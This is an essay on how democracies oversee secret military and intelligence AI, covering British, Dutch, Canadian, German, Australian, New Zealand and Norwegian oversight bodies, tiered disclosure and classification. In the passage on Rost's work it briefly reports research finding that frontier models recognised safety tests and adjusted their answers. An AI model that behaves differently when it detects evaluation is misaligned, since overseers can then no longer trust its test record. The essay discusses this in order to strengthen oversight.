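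Britain has used both expiry and review. In July 2014 Parliament rushed through an emergency law on keeping communications data that would expire at the end of 2016. The deadline led to the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which put most of the agencies' surveillance powers into one statute. The 2016 Act has no general expiry date, but it required the home secretary to report after about five and a half years on how it was working.

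This meant that the first assessment came from a minister who authorises some of the surveillance. The Home Office published its report in February 2023 and concluded that parts of the Act needed changing. The government then asked David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords who had reviewed terrorism laws, for an independent opinion. Anderson supported most of what the agencies wanted, and Parliament passed an amending act in April 2024.

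One of the changes directly affects AI. The 2016 Act imposed the same demanding procedure on every bulk personal dataset, meaning a large collection of records about people who are mostly of no intelligence interest. The agencies complained that this made even widely available data hard to use, including for training machine-learning models. The 2024 Act created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. A judicial commissioner, a senior judge who approves the use of surveillance powers, can now approve a category of such data, and the agency can then add datasets to it without returning to the judge each time. The Act also extended ordinary bulk dataset warrants from six months to twelve.

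The British review loosened the rules, much as NSPM-11 did, but the law required a report from the home secretary first, the government chose to seek an independent opinion as well, and members of both houses could propose amendments. More than a year passed between the Home Office's report and the new act. That would be slow for an agency waiting to train a model, but it gave opponents time to learn what the government was proposing.

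### Easy to update and easy to weaken

NSM-25 is evidence that a rule that is easy to update is also easy to weaken. Directive 3000.09 is a partial counterexample. Any defence secretary could have scrapped it, but the first version stayed in force for ten years under three presidents, and the 2023 version was still the latest public one in December 2026.

Horowitz may have part of the explanation. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a revised directive because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders suffer when their weapons fail, so they have reason to keep a rule that makes designers test them. They have much less reason to keep privacy rules. If a surveillance tool wrongly flags a resident, the person harmed will probably never know about it, and the agency loses only some staff time. Flexible rules are therefore probably most at risk of being weakened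 where mistakes hurt outsiders rather than the agency.

A statutory minimum would prevent the executive from changing some safeguards on its own, while leaving details to directives. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would put Directive 3000.09's review process into law and require ways for operators to intervene, manual control if a system fails, and records of how the system selected targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. An inspector could check these requirements, and they don't depend on which model is current.

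The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining which levels are appropriate. It gives the Pentagon's operational test office an important checking role, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in several rival bills, even though surveillance is where the agencies' own interests offer the least protection.

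Nguyen wants Congress to enact the revised weapons rules once the Pentagon issues them. That would make them more durable, but if Congress copied them without serious scrutiny, it would give the Pentagon's choices the force of law. Congress would do better to set a few duties in law, such as testing before use and keeping records, and leave error rates and test methods to a directive that officials revise every year.

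The executive can also work around a legislature that does not act. The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together, and a new combatant command needs authority from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the planners as writing that if legislation does not come, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This may be lawful, but it shows why a statutory minimum should forbid or require conduct rather than only grant authority, which the executive may be able to find elsewhere.

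An easier remedy is to publish reasons. For each change, an agency would print the old wording beside the new and explain what had changed in the technology or the evidence. Most of this need not be secret, because a rule can be public even when the systems it governs are not. Directive 3000.09, for example, has been public since 2012. Reasons that would reveal a capability could go to cleared overseers. NSPM-11 contains only a general complaint that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy", which does not explain, for example, why the list of prohibited uses had to be removed.

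Publishing the rule doesn't reveal how officials apply it. After the 2023 update, Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to say which weapons had gone through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Officials can also misdescribe the rule. In June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop", but the review exists to approve weapons that can attack without one. If officials describe a stricter rule to the public than the one they follow, outsiders may be unable to tell when the rule is later loosened.

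Independent advice before any loosening would deal with some of this, as Anderson's review did in Britain. The adviser may well support the change, which is also useful to know. The American experience is less encouraging. In 2023 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, recommended requiring court approval to search Section 702 data for information about Americans. Congress did not require it, and in January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. A requirement to seek advice needs a fallback for when the adviser's post is empty. Otherwise the executive can avoid unwelcome advice by keeping the post empty. The simplest fallback is to keep the old safeguard in force.

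The rules need an exception for real emergencies. An agency could suspend a safeguard for 30 days on its own authority, but the exception would end after that unless the adviser had reported on it. The agency could also offer another check in the safeguard's place, as the Netherlands did in 2024 when it replaced prior approval with continuous supervision for some cyber operations.

The adviser, not the agency, should decide whether a change loosens the rules, because the most important changes may be to definitions. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring tools such as Maven under Directive 3000.09. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update to disputed terms. A narrower definition, by contrast, could remove a weapon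 from the directive's scope without changing any of the directive's safeguards.

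## Deciding who is told what

An agency that publishes a rule but hides how the rule is applied has already decided that some people may know more than others. Tiered disclosure means making that decision deliberately, by giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same system. The public gets the least because enemies can read whatever the public reads. Judges and inspectors can be told far more because they will keep it confidential and may be able to act on it.

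### Six audiences

A dispute in 2026 illustrates most of the tiers. It concerned Section 702, the American law on collecting foreigners' communications, and the software agencies use to search what they collect.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court dealt with the problem first. The court can end, modify or limit the government's use of surveillance powers, and it makes the government report every breach it identifies, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Baratta's *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026) reported that on 17 March 2026 one of the court's judges found serious problems with the agencies' filtering tools. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a finding that the proposed approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies".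 A court like this can change what an agency does without telling anyone else. It mostly hears the government's side, though a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) notes that outside advisers must now take part in the court's annual Section 702 proceedings. No American court approves target-recognition software in advance, so no court reviews most military AI unless somebody sues, and then the case may depend on secret evidence.

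The cleared committees of Congress were told next. The Justice Department gave Congress the classified opinion in April, according to a letter reproduced in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Members of an intelligence committee can question officials in closed session and put conditions on secret budgets. The Senate committee's Republican chairman and Democratic vice-chairman asked the government to publish the opinion by 15 May, before the Senate debated the law's renewal, but the government refused.

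The whole legislature can change the law, which a committee cannot do alone, but most members need someone to tell them there is a reason to. In April Wyden (2026), an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, wrote to his colleagues that many members of Congress had been "left in the dark". In a public letter of 3 June, Wyden (2026) mentioned only "serious abuses" and told senators that they and their cleared staff could go to Senate Security to read a classified letter describing the court's findings. A senator who read it might vote differently but could not fully explain the vote to constituents.

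The public can vote, campaign and sue. It can also supply facts that officials lack. For example, the relatives of someone killed in a strike on a car may know what the car was carrying. In this case the public had little information to act on. A 2024 law gives the government 180 days to review the court's significant opinions for release, and Baratta reported that this period ended on 13 September with nothing published. EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November. By then Section 702 itself had lapsed, and EPIC described the court's order, which Americans could not read, as the only legal document allowing the programme to continue.

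The dispute did not depend on the other two audiences, a few leaders and a trusted auditor. In the United States, the president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert action to eight leaders of Congress, who can object in private but have little chance to take advice. A trusted auditor is a person or body outside the agency's chain of command, given access to secret material so that it can check the agency's work and report. Auditors can compare an agency's claims with its logs and rerun its tests, which the other audiences are rarely equipped to do. They usually cannot order changes, so their findings have to reach someone who can. The Pentagon's inspector general announced one such check in a memo published with redactions, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). Its recipients included the head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery.

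### Ways to release part of a secret

Overseers often publish a report with a classified annex. The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services publishes its reports and can put operational detail in a secret annex for ministers and a parliamentary committee. Wyden's pair of letters worked similarly. This method is most useful when the public part states the conclusion, because readers then know that an overseer found a breach even if they cannot learn how it happened. An agency can abuse the method by moving the conclusion into the annex.

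In September 2025, ODNI (2025) released a redacted version of the surveillance court's March 2025 opinion. Officials can therefore prepare such a document in about six months, which is roughly the time the law allows. The 2026 opinion may be more sensitive, but it would be surprising if redaction left nothing fit to publish.

Heavy redaction can leave a text that nobody can follow. The Just Security essay proposed that agencies write an unclassified summary in those cases. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians does this within its reports, replacing a passage with a short summary, marked as one, where deleting it would make the report hard to follow. Whoever writes a summary can soften bad news, so somebody who has read both versions should confirm that the public one is not misleading.

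Statistics can show the scale of an activity without identifying any operation. ODNI has published annual figures on surveillance since 2014. It counted 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, a fifth more than the 291,824 of the year before. A target can be a group or a foreign power, and the count leaves out people who merely wrote to a target, so it does not show how many people were surveilled. The reasons for a change often stay secret, and without them readers can misinterpret the figures. At the request of other agencies, the NSA revealed 24,487 identities of Americans and American organisations that it had masked in its reports, up from 12,873. ODNI attributes the increase, which could be mistaken for a surge in snooping, to a single report on foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure.

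The Just Security essay suggested similar statistics for AI systems that affect people in the United States. For a tool that flags suspects, the most useful ones would probably be how many people it flagged, how many of those flags analysts rejected, and how many of the rest produced nothing useful.

ODNI gives exact counts or good-faith estimates, which reveal more than a range would. American law lets technology companies report the number of secret surveillance orders they receive as a range, such as 0 to 499. Ranges are useful when the numbers are small, because an exact count might warn a target that an agency had noticed them. But ranges also hide trends, since a company whose orders rose from 20 to 480 would report the same range both times.

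Delayed release relies on secrets losing their value. American agencies are supposed to declassify most historically valuable records automatically after 25 years, unless an exemption applies. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) points to 9/11 Commission records that are approaching that age. They include 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of presidential intelligence briefings, all still classified against the commission's stated wishes. For an AI model, 25 years is far too long. A detector's blind spot could stop mattering within a year or two, once nobody uses the detector, unless its replacement was trained on the same data and has the same weakness. A sensible trigger for release would be the model's retirement, plus a test showing that its successor does not share the flaw.

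Finally, an agency can publish a rule but hide how it applies it, as the Pentagon does with its directive on autonomous weapons. Along with the 2025 opinion, ODNI released redacted procedures on whom agencies may target, how they must handle Americans' information and how they may search the data. Outsiders can debate whether those rules are good, but only a court or an auditor can check whether an analyst followed them in a particular case.

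### A target-recognition model, tier by tier

Suppose an army uses a vision model to mark military trucks in drone video, and an analyst confirms each mark. In a test on 1,000 images that each contain a truck, the model misses 120. It misses 60 of the 900 trucks in the open and 60 of the 100 under a particular kind of netting. The table shows one reasonable way to decide who is told what.

| | Public | Whole legislature | Cleared committee | A few leaders | Trusted auditor | Court |
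|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finds military trucks in drone video; a person confirms | Also the cost and number of users | Each command's use | Use in an operation too sensitive for the committee | Every use, with logs | The use in dispute |
| Legal basis | The law and directive that apply | Summary of the lawyers' reasoning | Full legal opinion | Opinion on that operation | Full opinion and signed approvals | The government's full argument |
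| Error rates | Misses 12% of trucks; overall false-alarm rate | Also the change since the last version | Rates for each condition | Rates for that operation's conditions | Result for every image | Rates that bear on the case |
| Test conditions | Whether an outsider chose the images | Whether the tests resembled real use | A description, including the netting problem | Whether the tests covered that operation | The images, settings and model | An expert's account, given in secret |
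| Incidents | Yearly number and known civilian deaths | Number by severity, and what changed | A report on each serious one | Prompt notice of any in that operation | All records, including near misses | Full record of the one in dispute |
| Supplier | Company and contract value | Main contract terms | Subcontractors and data sources | Any supplier whose role is secret | Contract and record of model changes | Records that bear on the case |

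For most systems, the leaders' column should be empty. A tool with as many users as the Maven Smart System can hardly be too sensitive to disclose to a cleared committee, although a particular operation that uses it might be. The court's column covers less because judges rule only on the case before them, but they may need nearly all the information about that case.

The army can publish the 12% miss rate because an enemy can do little with it. A commander moving ten trucks learns that the model will probably miss one or so, but not how to make it miss the others. He could learn that from the breakdown by condition, which shows that netting raises a truck's chance of escaping notice from about 7% to 60%.

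The overall figure can mislead, though, because it depends on the mix of images. If half the test trucks had been under netting, the same model would have missed about 33% of them all. An army that wanted a flattering figure could test mostly on trucks in the open. The public figure is therefore much more reliable if an auditor has seen the images and confirmed that they show conditions similar to those in which the army uses the model.

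Some averages are too revealing to publish. If the model missed 60% of trucks everywhere, publishing that figure would show an enemy that the system works poorly. The army could reasonably publish a range instead, or delay publication until it had fixed the problem, but the committee should then ask why the model is in use. The rate of false alarms, such as farm vehicles marked as military trucks, is usually easier to release because it mostly describes a danger to bystanders, who have the strongest claim to be told about it.

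### Who decides, and who can appeal

In practice, the agency that owns the secret usually picks the tier. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, counted 1,661 delegations of authority to originally classify information in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Other staff follow written guides that record those original decisions. The office checked nine guides from three organisations and found defects in eight. Some failed to list the right authorising official or lacked a signature, some did not give a classification level for each item, and some gave no specific reasons. Nine guides are too few to describe the whole government, but any guide without reasons is a problem because people who want to appeal a decision have no reasoning to challenge.

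People with authorised access to classified information can challenge its classification. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2018) noted that government employees brought hundreds of challenges in 2017. In fiscal year 2024, only one challenge reached the government's appeals panel, from someone with authorised access at the NSA. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were classified.

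Members of the public can ask an agency to review a document, appeal within the agency if it refuses, and then appeal to the same panel, whose members all come from the executive branch. In fiscal year 2024, the panel decided 14 of these appeals and closed another 44 because they were ineligible or withdrawn. It received 34 new ones, and about 1,200 were waiting. At that rate, the panel would need about 50 years to clear the queue.

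A lawsuit can be faster, but judges also struggle to make agencies hurry. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, described a case in which the FBI missed a judge's 10 April deadline to process 28 pages about its breaches of the Section 702 rules.

Delay favours the agency in all these procedures, because the document stays secret until somebody decides otherwise. The 180-day limit has the same flaw, because it has no stated consequence if officials ignore it. One remedy is to have an auditor who has read the document publish a short summary if the agency misses the deadline, unless the agency persuades a judge to stop it. Agencies would object that an auditor might misjudge what is dangerous to publish, and sometimes they would be right, so the judge should see the summary before it comes out.

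Material should move down a tier when the reason for secrecy ends, for example because a model has been retired, the supplier has announced the contract, or an enemy has clearly discovered the weakness. Somebody then has to change the markings. The Department of the Air Force (2026) cleared its AI strategy for open publication in April 2026, but the published copy still carries the words "not for public release". The strategy was never classified, so the mistake did little harm, but a careful employee who found that copy in a shared folder might well refuse to pass it on.

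### The Pentagon's classification pilot

The Pentagon hopes AI can do some of this sorting. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial to start within six months, Lawrence reported. The trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If it succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now.

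The present system is poor enough to justify an experiment. An Air Force notice in August described frequent over-classification, high error rates, a paper backlog of about 140 million pages and hundreds of officials working with old software. The State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables by June 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. That is only a partial precedent, because those cables were already due for declassification review, whereas the Pentagon's tool would affect decisions about new secrets.

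A tool that learns from past decisions will probably learn past habits too. If officials marked too much as secret and their guides gave no reasons, the software would have little to learn better judgement from. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which models it would use. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said automation could reduce misclassification but might also make mistakes faster, such as sharing something with allies that nobody meant to release.

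The trial's exit test should count over-classification and under-classification separately, because a tool that marked every page top secret would get a perfect score if only under-classification counted. An outside auditor could collect a sample of documents, have experienced reviewers agree on the right level for each, and count how often ACME sets the level too high and how often too low. The auditor should also test the officials ACME would replace, since they may do worse.

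### How tiering fails

The most common failure is over-classification. The Information Security Oversight Office's director called it one of several "longstanding systemic issues" that erode public trust and endanger national security. Of the 33 documents that the appeals panel reviewed in fiscal year 2024, it released 20 in full and six in part. These figures overstate the problem, because people appeal when they expect to win, and documents become less sensitive with age. One set that the panel released in full concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961. Still, officials have an incentive to withhold too much, because they rarely suffer for it but may lose their careers if they release too much.

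The opposite failure happens when individually harmless items reveal a secret in combination. Wallin raised this risk too, and the truck detector shows how it could happen. The army publishes the overall result, 120 misses in 1,000 images. A year later one of its engineers mentions at a conference that the model missed only 60 of the 900 trucks in the open. Anyone can subtract and find that it missed 60 of the remaining 100. A public contract notice asking for pictures of vehicles under netting then reveals what hid those trucks, and the enemy knows to buy netting.

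Because almost any fact might reveal a secret when combined with others, agencies can use this danger to justify withholding anything. They should have to show a cleared reviewer which facts combine and what they would reveal. A single office could also help by keeping a record of everything released about each system, because no individual official can remember it all. Software like ACME might eventually be good at finding revealing combinations, if it compares each new release with the old ones instead of judging every document alone. An adversary can run the same kind of search on whatever is already public.

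A briefing can also fail because the person briefed is not allowed to discuss it with anyone. In July 2003 the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Jay Rockefeller, attended a restricted briefing on the NSA's surveillance without court orders. He then wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult his staff, and so felt unable to evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. The public learned of the programme from a newspaper more than two years later. Someone briefed in the same way on an AI system would find it even harder to judge the answers they were given, but officials could still say afterwards that they had informed Congress. Allowing each leader one cleared technical adviser would make the briefing much more useful while adding very few people to those who know about the system.

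### Does openness earn trust?

American intelligence agencies began publishing more after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, largely to regain public confidence. In early 2019 Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, asked whether this had worked and found little data. He thought most people probably neither trust nor distrust the agencies, and that openness by itself might just as easily increase opposition as trust. He expected trust to come mainly from competence and integrity.

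Aftergood did see one benefit, which was that public argument had become more precise. The debate over Section 215, the law behind the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, dealt with real powers and policy choices, whereas the controversy over the Echelon surveillance programme in the 1990s had been vague. This is an experienced observer's judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that precise public argument is a better aim for disclosure about AI than trust. People who learn that a detector misses 12% of trucks may trust it less, perhaps rightly, but they will at least be arguing about something true. He also noted that the new openness had not extended to covert action, satellites, procurement or contracting, areas that include much of what outsiders would want to know about military AI.

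*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) sorts the obstacles to overseeing AI by cause and argues that some of them remain however much is disclosed. Forced disclosure solves the problem when a company is merely hiding a trade secret. It helps somewhat when there is too much to review, or when unelected experts turn broad legal principles into technical standards. In Rost's view, it does not help when nobody can reliably verify what a system can do, when the system behaves differently under test, or when an organisation sets, runs and judges its own checks.

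The evidence for this scheme is thin. Rost rated six arrangements by himself, ranging from sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments, and none involved intelligence or defence. He offers the pattern as a hypothesis and accepts that weak institutions might explain it just as well as powerful AI does.

The truck detector is mostly at the easier end of his scale, because testers can count its misses. A chatbot or an AI agent may be different. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with an accuracy approaching 80% and adjusted their answers. If a model does that, its test record could be accurate, complete and available to every tier, and still be a poor guide to how the model behaves when an analyst uses it. Samples of its real work, taken without notice, would be better evidence. An overseer would also want the power to switch the model off, which,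 as Rost points out, does not require understanding it.

His last category fits American practice uncomfortably well, since NSPM-11 lets agencies review their own AI guidance and grant their own waivers. Even if such an agency published everything it wrote about its systems, readers would still have only the agency's own account.

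## Giving independent bodies access and powers

Outsiders can go beyond an agency's own account only if they have a legal right to inspect its work themselves. In the United States, inspectors general inside the departments do much of this inspection. Many other democracies rely on a standing oversight body, which is a permanent institution set up by statute, separate from the agencies, with legal powers to inspect or approve what they do. Legislators mostly designed these bodies to check surveillance, so they usually encounter AI as another way of collecting or sifting people's communications.

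### Checking before and checking after

Prior approval requires an agency to get independent permission before it acts. This can stop a bad plan before it harms anyone, but the approver must rely on a forecast, usually written by the agency itself. After-the-fact review lets independent inspectors examine what the agency has done, using logs and results, but it comes too late to protect some of the people affected.

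Regular inspections can reveal that a model has changed after approval sooner than a renewal application would. Suppose an intelligence service asks a judge for permission to run a model over intercepted messages for twelve months. In tests, the model flags 200 people a month, 50 of them wrongly. The judge accepts that analysts will read 50 innocent people's messages a month, and approves. Then the supplier updates the model, and it flags 1,000 people a month, 800 of them wrongly. The approval is still valid, because the purpose and the legal basis are the same. The judge learns of the change when the service applies for a renewal. If the update is equally likely to come at any point in the year, that is six months later on average, after analysts have read the messages of about 4,800 wrongly flagged people. An inspector who visits every three months would find the problem after about six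 weeks and 1,200 people on average, if they look at the right log.

The judge could attach conditions, for example that permission lapses if the supplier changes the model or if the model flags more than 300 people in a month. The service has little reason to report that its permission has lapsed, so the monthly limit works only if an inspector can check the count in the logs.

Without such a condition, the law may not treat a new model as a change. Horsley (2026), in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, explains that in New Zealand a warrant authorises an intrusion, such as covert surveillance in a private place, and not the use of AI itself. An agency that swapped one model for another would presumably not need a new warrant.

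### Britain

In Britain, a minister issues the warrant for the more intrusive kinds of surveillance, and a judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases the agency can start before the commissioner approves, but the commissioner must decide within three working days. A refusal binds the minister, who can only ask the chief commissioner, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to reconsider. The prime minister appoints the commissioners, who are all serving or former senior judges.

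The commissioner's office, IPCO, also inspects about 600 public authorities, including the intelligence agencies. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 393 inspections that year and more than 300,000 authorisations, most of them for communications data, meaning records of who contacted whom and when. Authorities must by law give the commissioners the documents they ask for and access to their systems. But in 2023 the foreign secretary refused to release certain assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, challenged the refusal and got the documents in September 2024, a delay in which an agency could replace an AI model more than once.

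The Home Office funds IPCO, although the home secretary signs many of the warrants that IPCO's judges check. It allocated £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, while applications for communications data rose by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024. Leveson warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections, or slower answers to data requests. Agencies and police forces would complain loudly about slow answers but probably not about fewer inspections, which are the most likely way to discover that a model has changed.

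A Technology Advisory Panel gives the commissioners technical advice. Computer Weekly describes it as six experts, including academics and former spies, and asks whether they are capable of overseeing the intelligence community. The commissioner chooses the chair, and IPCO (2026) announced that Dame Muffy Calder, a computer scientist, would serve another two years in the role. The panel has written a guide to judging whether a use of AI is proportionate. According to UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers*, the guide sets out questions for four stages of a model's life, including one at the first stage about the policy for retraining and testing it. A judge could use that question to find out before approval what will happen when the model changes.

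IPCO's inspectors now use a separate framework to identify AI that falls within their limited remit. IPCO (2025) defines its interest as AI used with investigatory powers, especially where it affects privacy or widens surveillance. The office oversees the armed forces when they intercept communications or run informants, but a model that marks vehicles in battlefield drone video would normally be outside its remit. It has apparently not published a review of any particular agency's AI.

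### The Netherlands

The Netherlands splits oversight of its general intelligence service (AIVD) and its military one (MIVD) between two bodies. The TIB, a board of three with at least two experienced judges, decides whether a minister's permission to use an intrusive power is lawful, and its refusals are binding. The CTIVD, a review committee, checks what the services do during and after an operation. It can enter their premises and search their systems directly. The government appoints the members of both bodies from parliament's nominations, and the CTIVD's funding comes through the budget of the prime minister's ministry. Neither body covers the rest of the armed forces.

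The services complained that prior approval was too slow for tracking hackers who change servers within hours. A temporary law, in force since July 2024, therefore moved some checks from before an operation to during it. It applies mainly to investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. If a known target moves to another device, the services can follow without asking the TIB again, and the CTIVD judges the technical risks of a hack during the hack itself. In exchange, the CTIVD's oversight division gained the power to order the services to stop an operation and destroy data. Previously, only its complaints division could do this. Ministers can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. The law expires after four years.

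The TIB's technical member, Bert Hubert, resigned over the change in 2022 because the law would remove much of what he was there to assess. His objection was reasonable, since a risk that nobody independent examines beforehand may already have caused damage by the time the CTIVD finds it. But supervision during an operation suits software that changes, provided the supervisor is watching and can stop the operation.

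The CTIVD was not ready to supervise operations under the new law until 1 October 2025, fifteen months after the law took effect. Even then it was not ready to supervise automated analysis of data intercepted in bulk, which is the part closest to AI. The CTIVD called 2024 a turbulent year with many changes of members and staff. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, describes a year of new members and many new staff in which it completed its supervision arrangements for the law. The TIB would not assess requests under the new law unless the CTIVD could supervise the resulting operations. This was one of the better-designed safeguards in any of these countries, because it stopped the government from removing the old check before the new one existed.

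The CTIVD has published several reviews of automated analysis. Its report on automated open-source research, linked from AIVD's *CTIVD-rapport NR 74 over Automated OSINT* (2022), covered tools that search huge amounts of public and commercially available data at once. The committee thought the law's safeguards were too weak for such powerful tools. Another CTIVD review, *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens*, examined the filters that decide which bulk intercepts the services keep. It found that the services used definitions inconsistently and lacked some of the checks needed to make the filters work properly. In some cases the services were allowed to keep only metadata (data about a message, such as its sender and time), but it was unclear whether they followed that rule. The committee said it would monitor the changes it had recommended.

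In 2026 the CTIVD returned to bulk datasets, which mostly concern people the services are not investigating. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom summarised the findings in *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026): too many people had access to too much data, and the services kept it too long and used it for purposes the rules did not allow. The committee made thirteen recommendations. In reply, the AIVD and MIVD (2026) attributed many of the findings to technical data management and internal checks on access. They are building software that ends a user's access when the permission behind it expires, and they promised more extensive logging. Better logs would also help with overseeing AI, because without them a reviewer cannot tell which data went into a model or who saw its output.

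### Canada and Germany

Canada also separates approval from review. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge appointed by the cabinet, examines ministers' authorisations for the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications. Lux Ex Umbra's *What the overseer saw* (2026), a post on a blog about Canadian signals intelligence, notes that authorisations last up to 12 months and take effect only if the commissioner approves them. The commissioner works from the minister's file and does not inspect systems, so the case of the updated model applies almost exactly.

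Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is responsible for inspecting national security and intelligence work in every federal department, including defence. The cabinet appoints its members after the prime minister consults the other party leaders, and parliament approves its budget. Its recommendations are not binding, but it tracks whether agencies carry them out.

In October 2025 NSIRA began what is probably the broadest review of secret AI by any of these bodies. The notification letter, NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), went to the prime minister and twelve other ministers, with copies to the heads of the spy agencies, the chief of the defence staff and the president of the food inspection agency. The reviewers will ask how each department defines, uses and governs AI. They can see everything,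 including legally privileged material, except cabinet confidences, and may inspect some technical systems directly.

The federal police welcomed external review in a statement reported by CJME. CSIS and CSE said in 2024 that there were limits to what they could disclose publicly about AI, but those limits do not apply to NSIRA. CSIS planned to pilot AI for transcribing audio and translating documents early in 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). NSIRA had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026. It described the review as a baseline for later work, so the first report may describe the agencies' use of AI more than judge it.

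Germany's Independent Control Council has some of the strongest powers and one of the narrowest remits. Legislators created it after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, needed court-like supervision even when it spied on foreigners abroad. Six senior judges approve the BND's bulk interception and foreign hacking in advance, and the BND must obey them. A second branch of the council inspects how the BND handles the data. A parliamentary committee, the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, elects the judges for twelve-year terms and covers the council in its own report. The council's budget is separate from that of the chancellor's office, which supervises the BND.

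The 2021 law that set up the council lets its inspectors enter BND premises and use IT systems that the BND alone controls. The inspectors have no authority over the domestic service or the armed forces' reconnaissance units. The council has apparently published no review of AI.

### Australia and New Zealand

Neither country's inspector-general of intelligence approves operations in advance. Both review them, and neither can order an agency to change anything.

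Australia's inspector-general, IGIS, can enter agency premises, retrieve records from their systems without help and compel witnesses to testify on oath. The governor-general appoints the inspector-general on the government's advice, and the office belongs to the attorney-general's portfolio. In June 2026 its remit expanded from mainly six intelligence agencies to ten. These include three in the defence portfolio, but the rest of the armed forces remain outside its remit.

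The office is small for this job. IGIS's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) lists 49 ongoing employees and says that slow security vetting and a competitive labour market had kept the office below its planned size. IGIS's *Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026) mentions only one dedicated technical adviser, who is on secondment. The office does not use AI in its core oversight work.

IGIS usually publishes only summaries of its inquiries, according to its *Publications* page, but it released a report on AI. The inspector-general at the time, Christopher Jessup, sent written questions to the six agencies in January 2024, followed up on some answers and finished in April. In *Preliminary Inquiry*, Jessup (2024) found no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights. Agencies were using AI mainly to help analysts make sense of large datasets, and none let it act or decide by itself, though a small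 number wanted to explore more autonomy. Some used AI to monitor and audit other AI models. He recommended that agencies keep improving their governance, make their systems easier to audit, and keep talking to the officials who write AI policy. The public report includes no response from the agencies.

This is only partly reassuring, because Jessup relied heavily on what the agencies told him and does not describe running a model or comparing its output with known answers. He also concluded that his office did not need to change its approach immediately, but that conclusion is much less useful after two and a half years of new models.

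New Zealand's inspector-general, Brendan Horsley, carried out his AI review in two parts. The first, published in August 2024, was a research report on AI rules in New Zealand and abroad, and on the difficulties of overseeing AI. For the second, he examined how the country's two intelligence agencies, the domestic service NZSIS and the signals agency GCSB, assess, approve and use AI. That report is classified, but he published a summary in June 2026.

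Horsley found the agencies cautious. Neither relied on AI output for decisions, and staff seemed to understand that a person had to verify it. But guidance was scattered across document systems, and some records described the risks poorly. The agencies told him they were fixing some of these gaps. They had also set up a specialist group to write an AI risk framework and keep a central list of systems. Horsley is now discussing with them how to build access for his office into new tools while adoption is at an early stage, which he calls critical. An agency can fairly easily add a log that inspectors can read when it installs a system, but may find it very difficult to reconstruct one later.

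The governor-general appoints New Zealand's inspector-general on parliament's recommendation, and the justice budget covers the office's running costs. The office can enter the two intelligence agencies' premises and see their records, but it does not oversee the armed forces.

### Norway

The EOS Committee, whose name is a Norwegian abbreviation for intelligence, surveillance and security, has seven members elected by parliament. Members work about 20% of a full-time job, and the chair about 30%. Five have been politicians from different parties, and the other two have legal and technological expertise. A permanent secretariat with a technology department supports them. The committee spent 52 million kroner and carried out 18 inspections in 2025, according to its *Annual report for 2025* (2026).

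The committee's best power is that its members and staff can search the services' systems directly, without the services being told what they searched for. This matters because an agency that knows an inspector's questions in advance can prepare its answers. The committee cannot give the services orders, and its access has gaps, but it reports its criticism to parliament.

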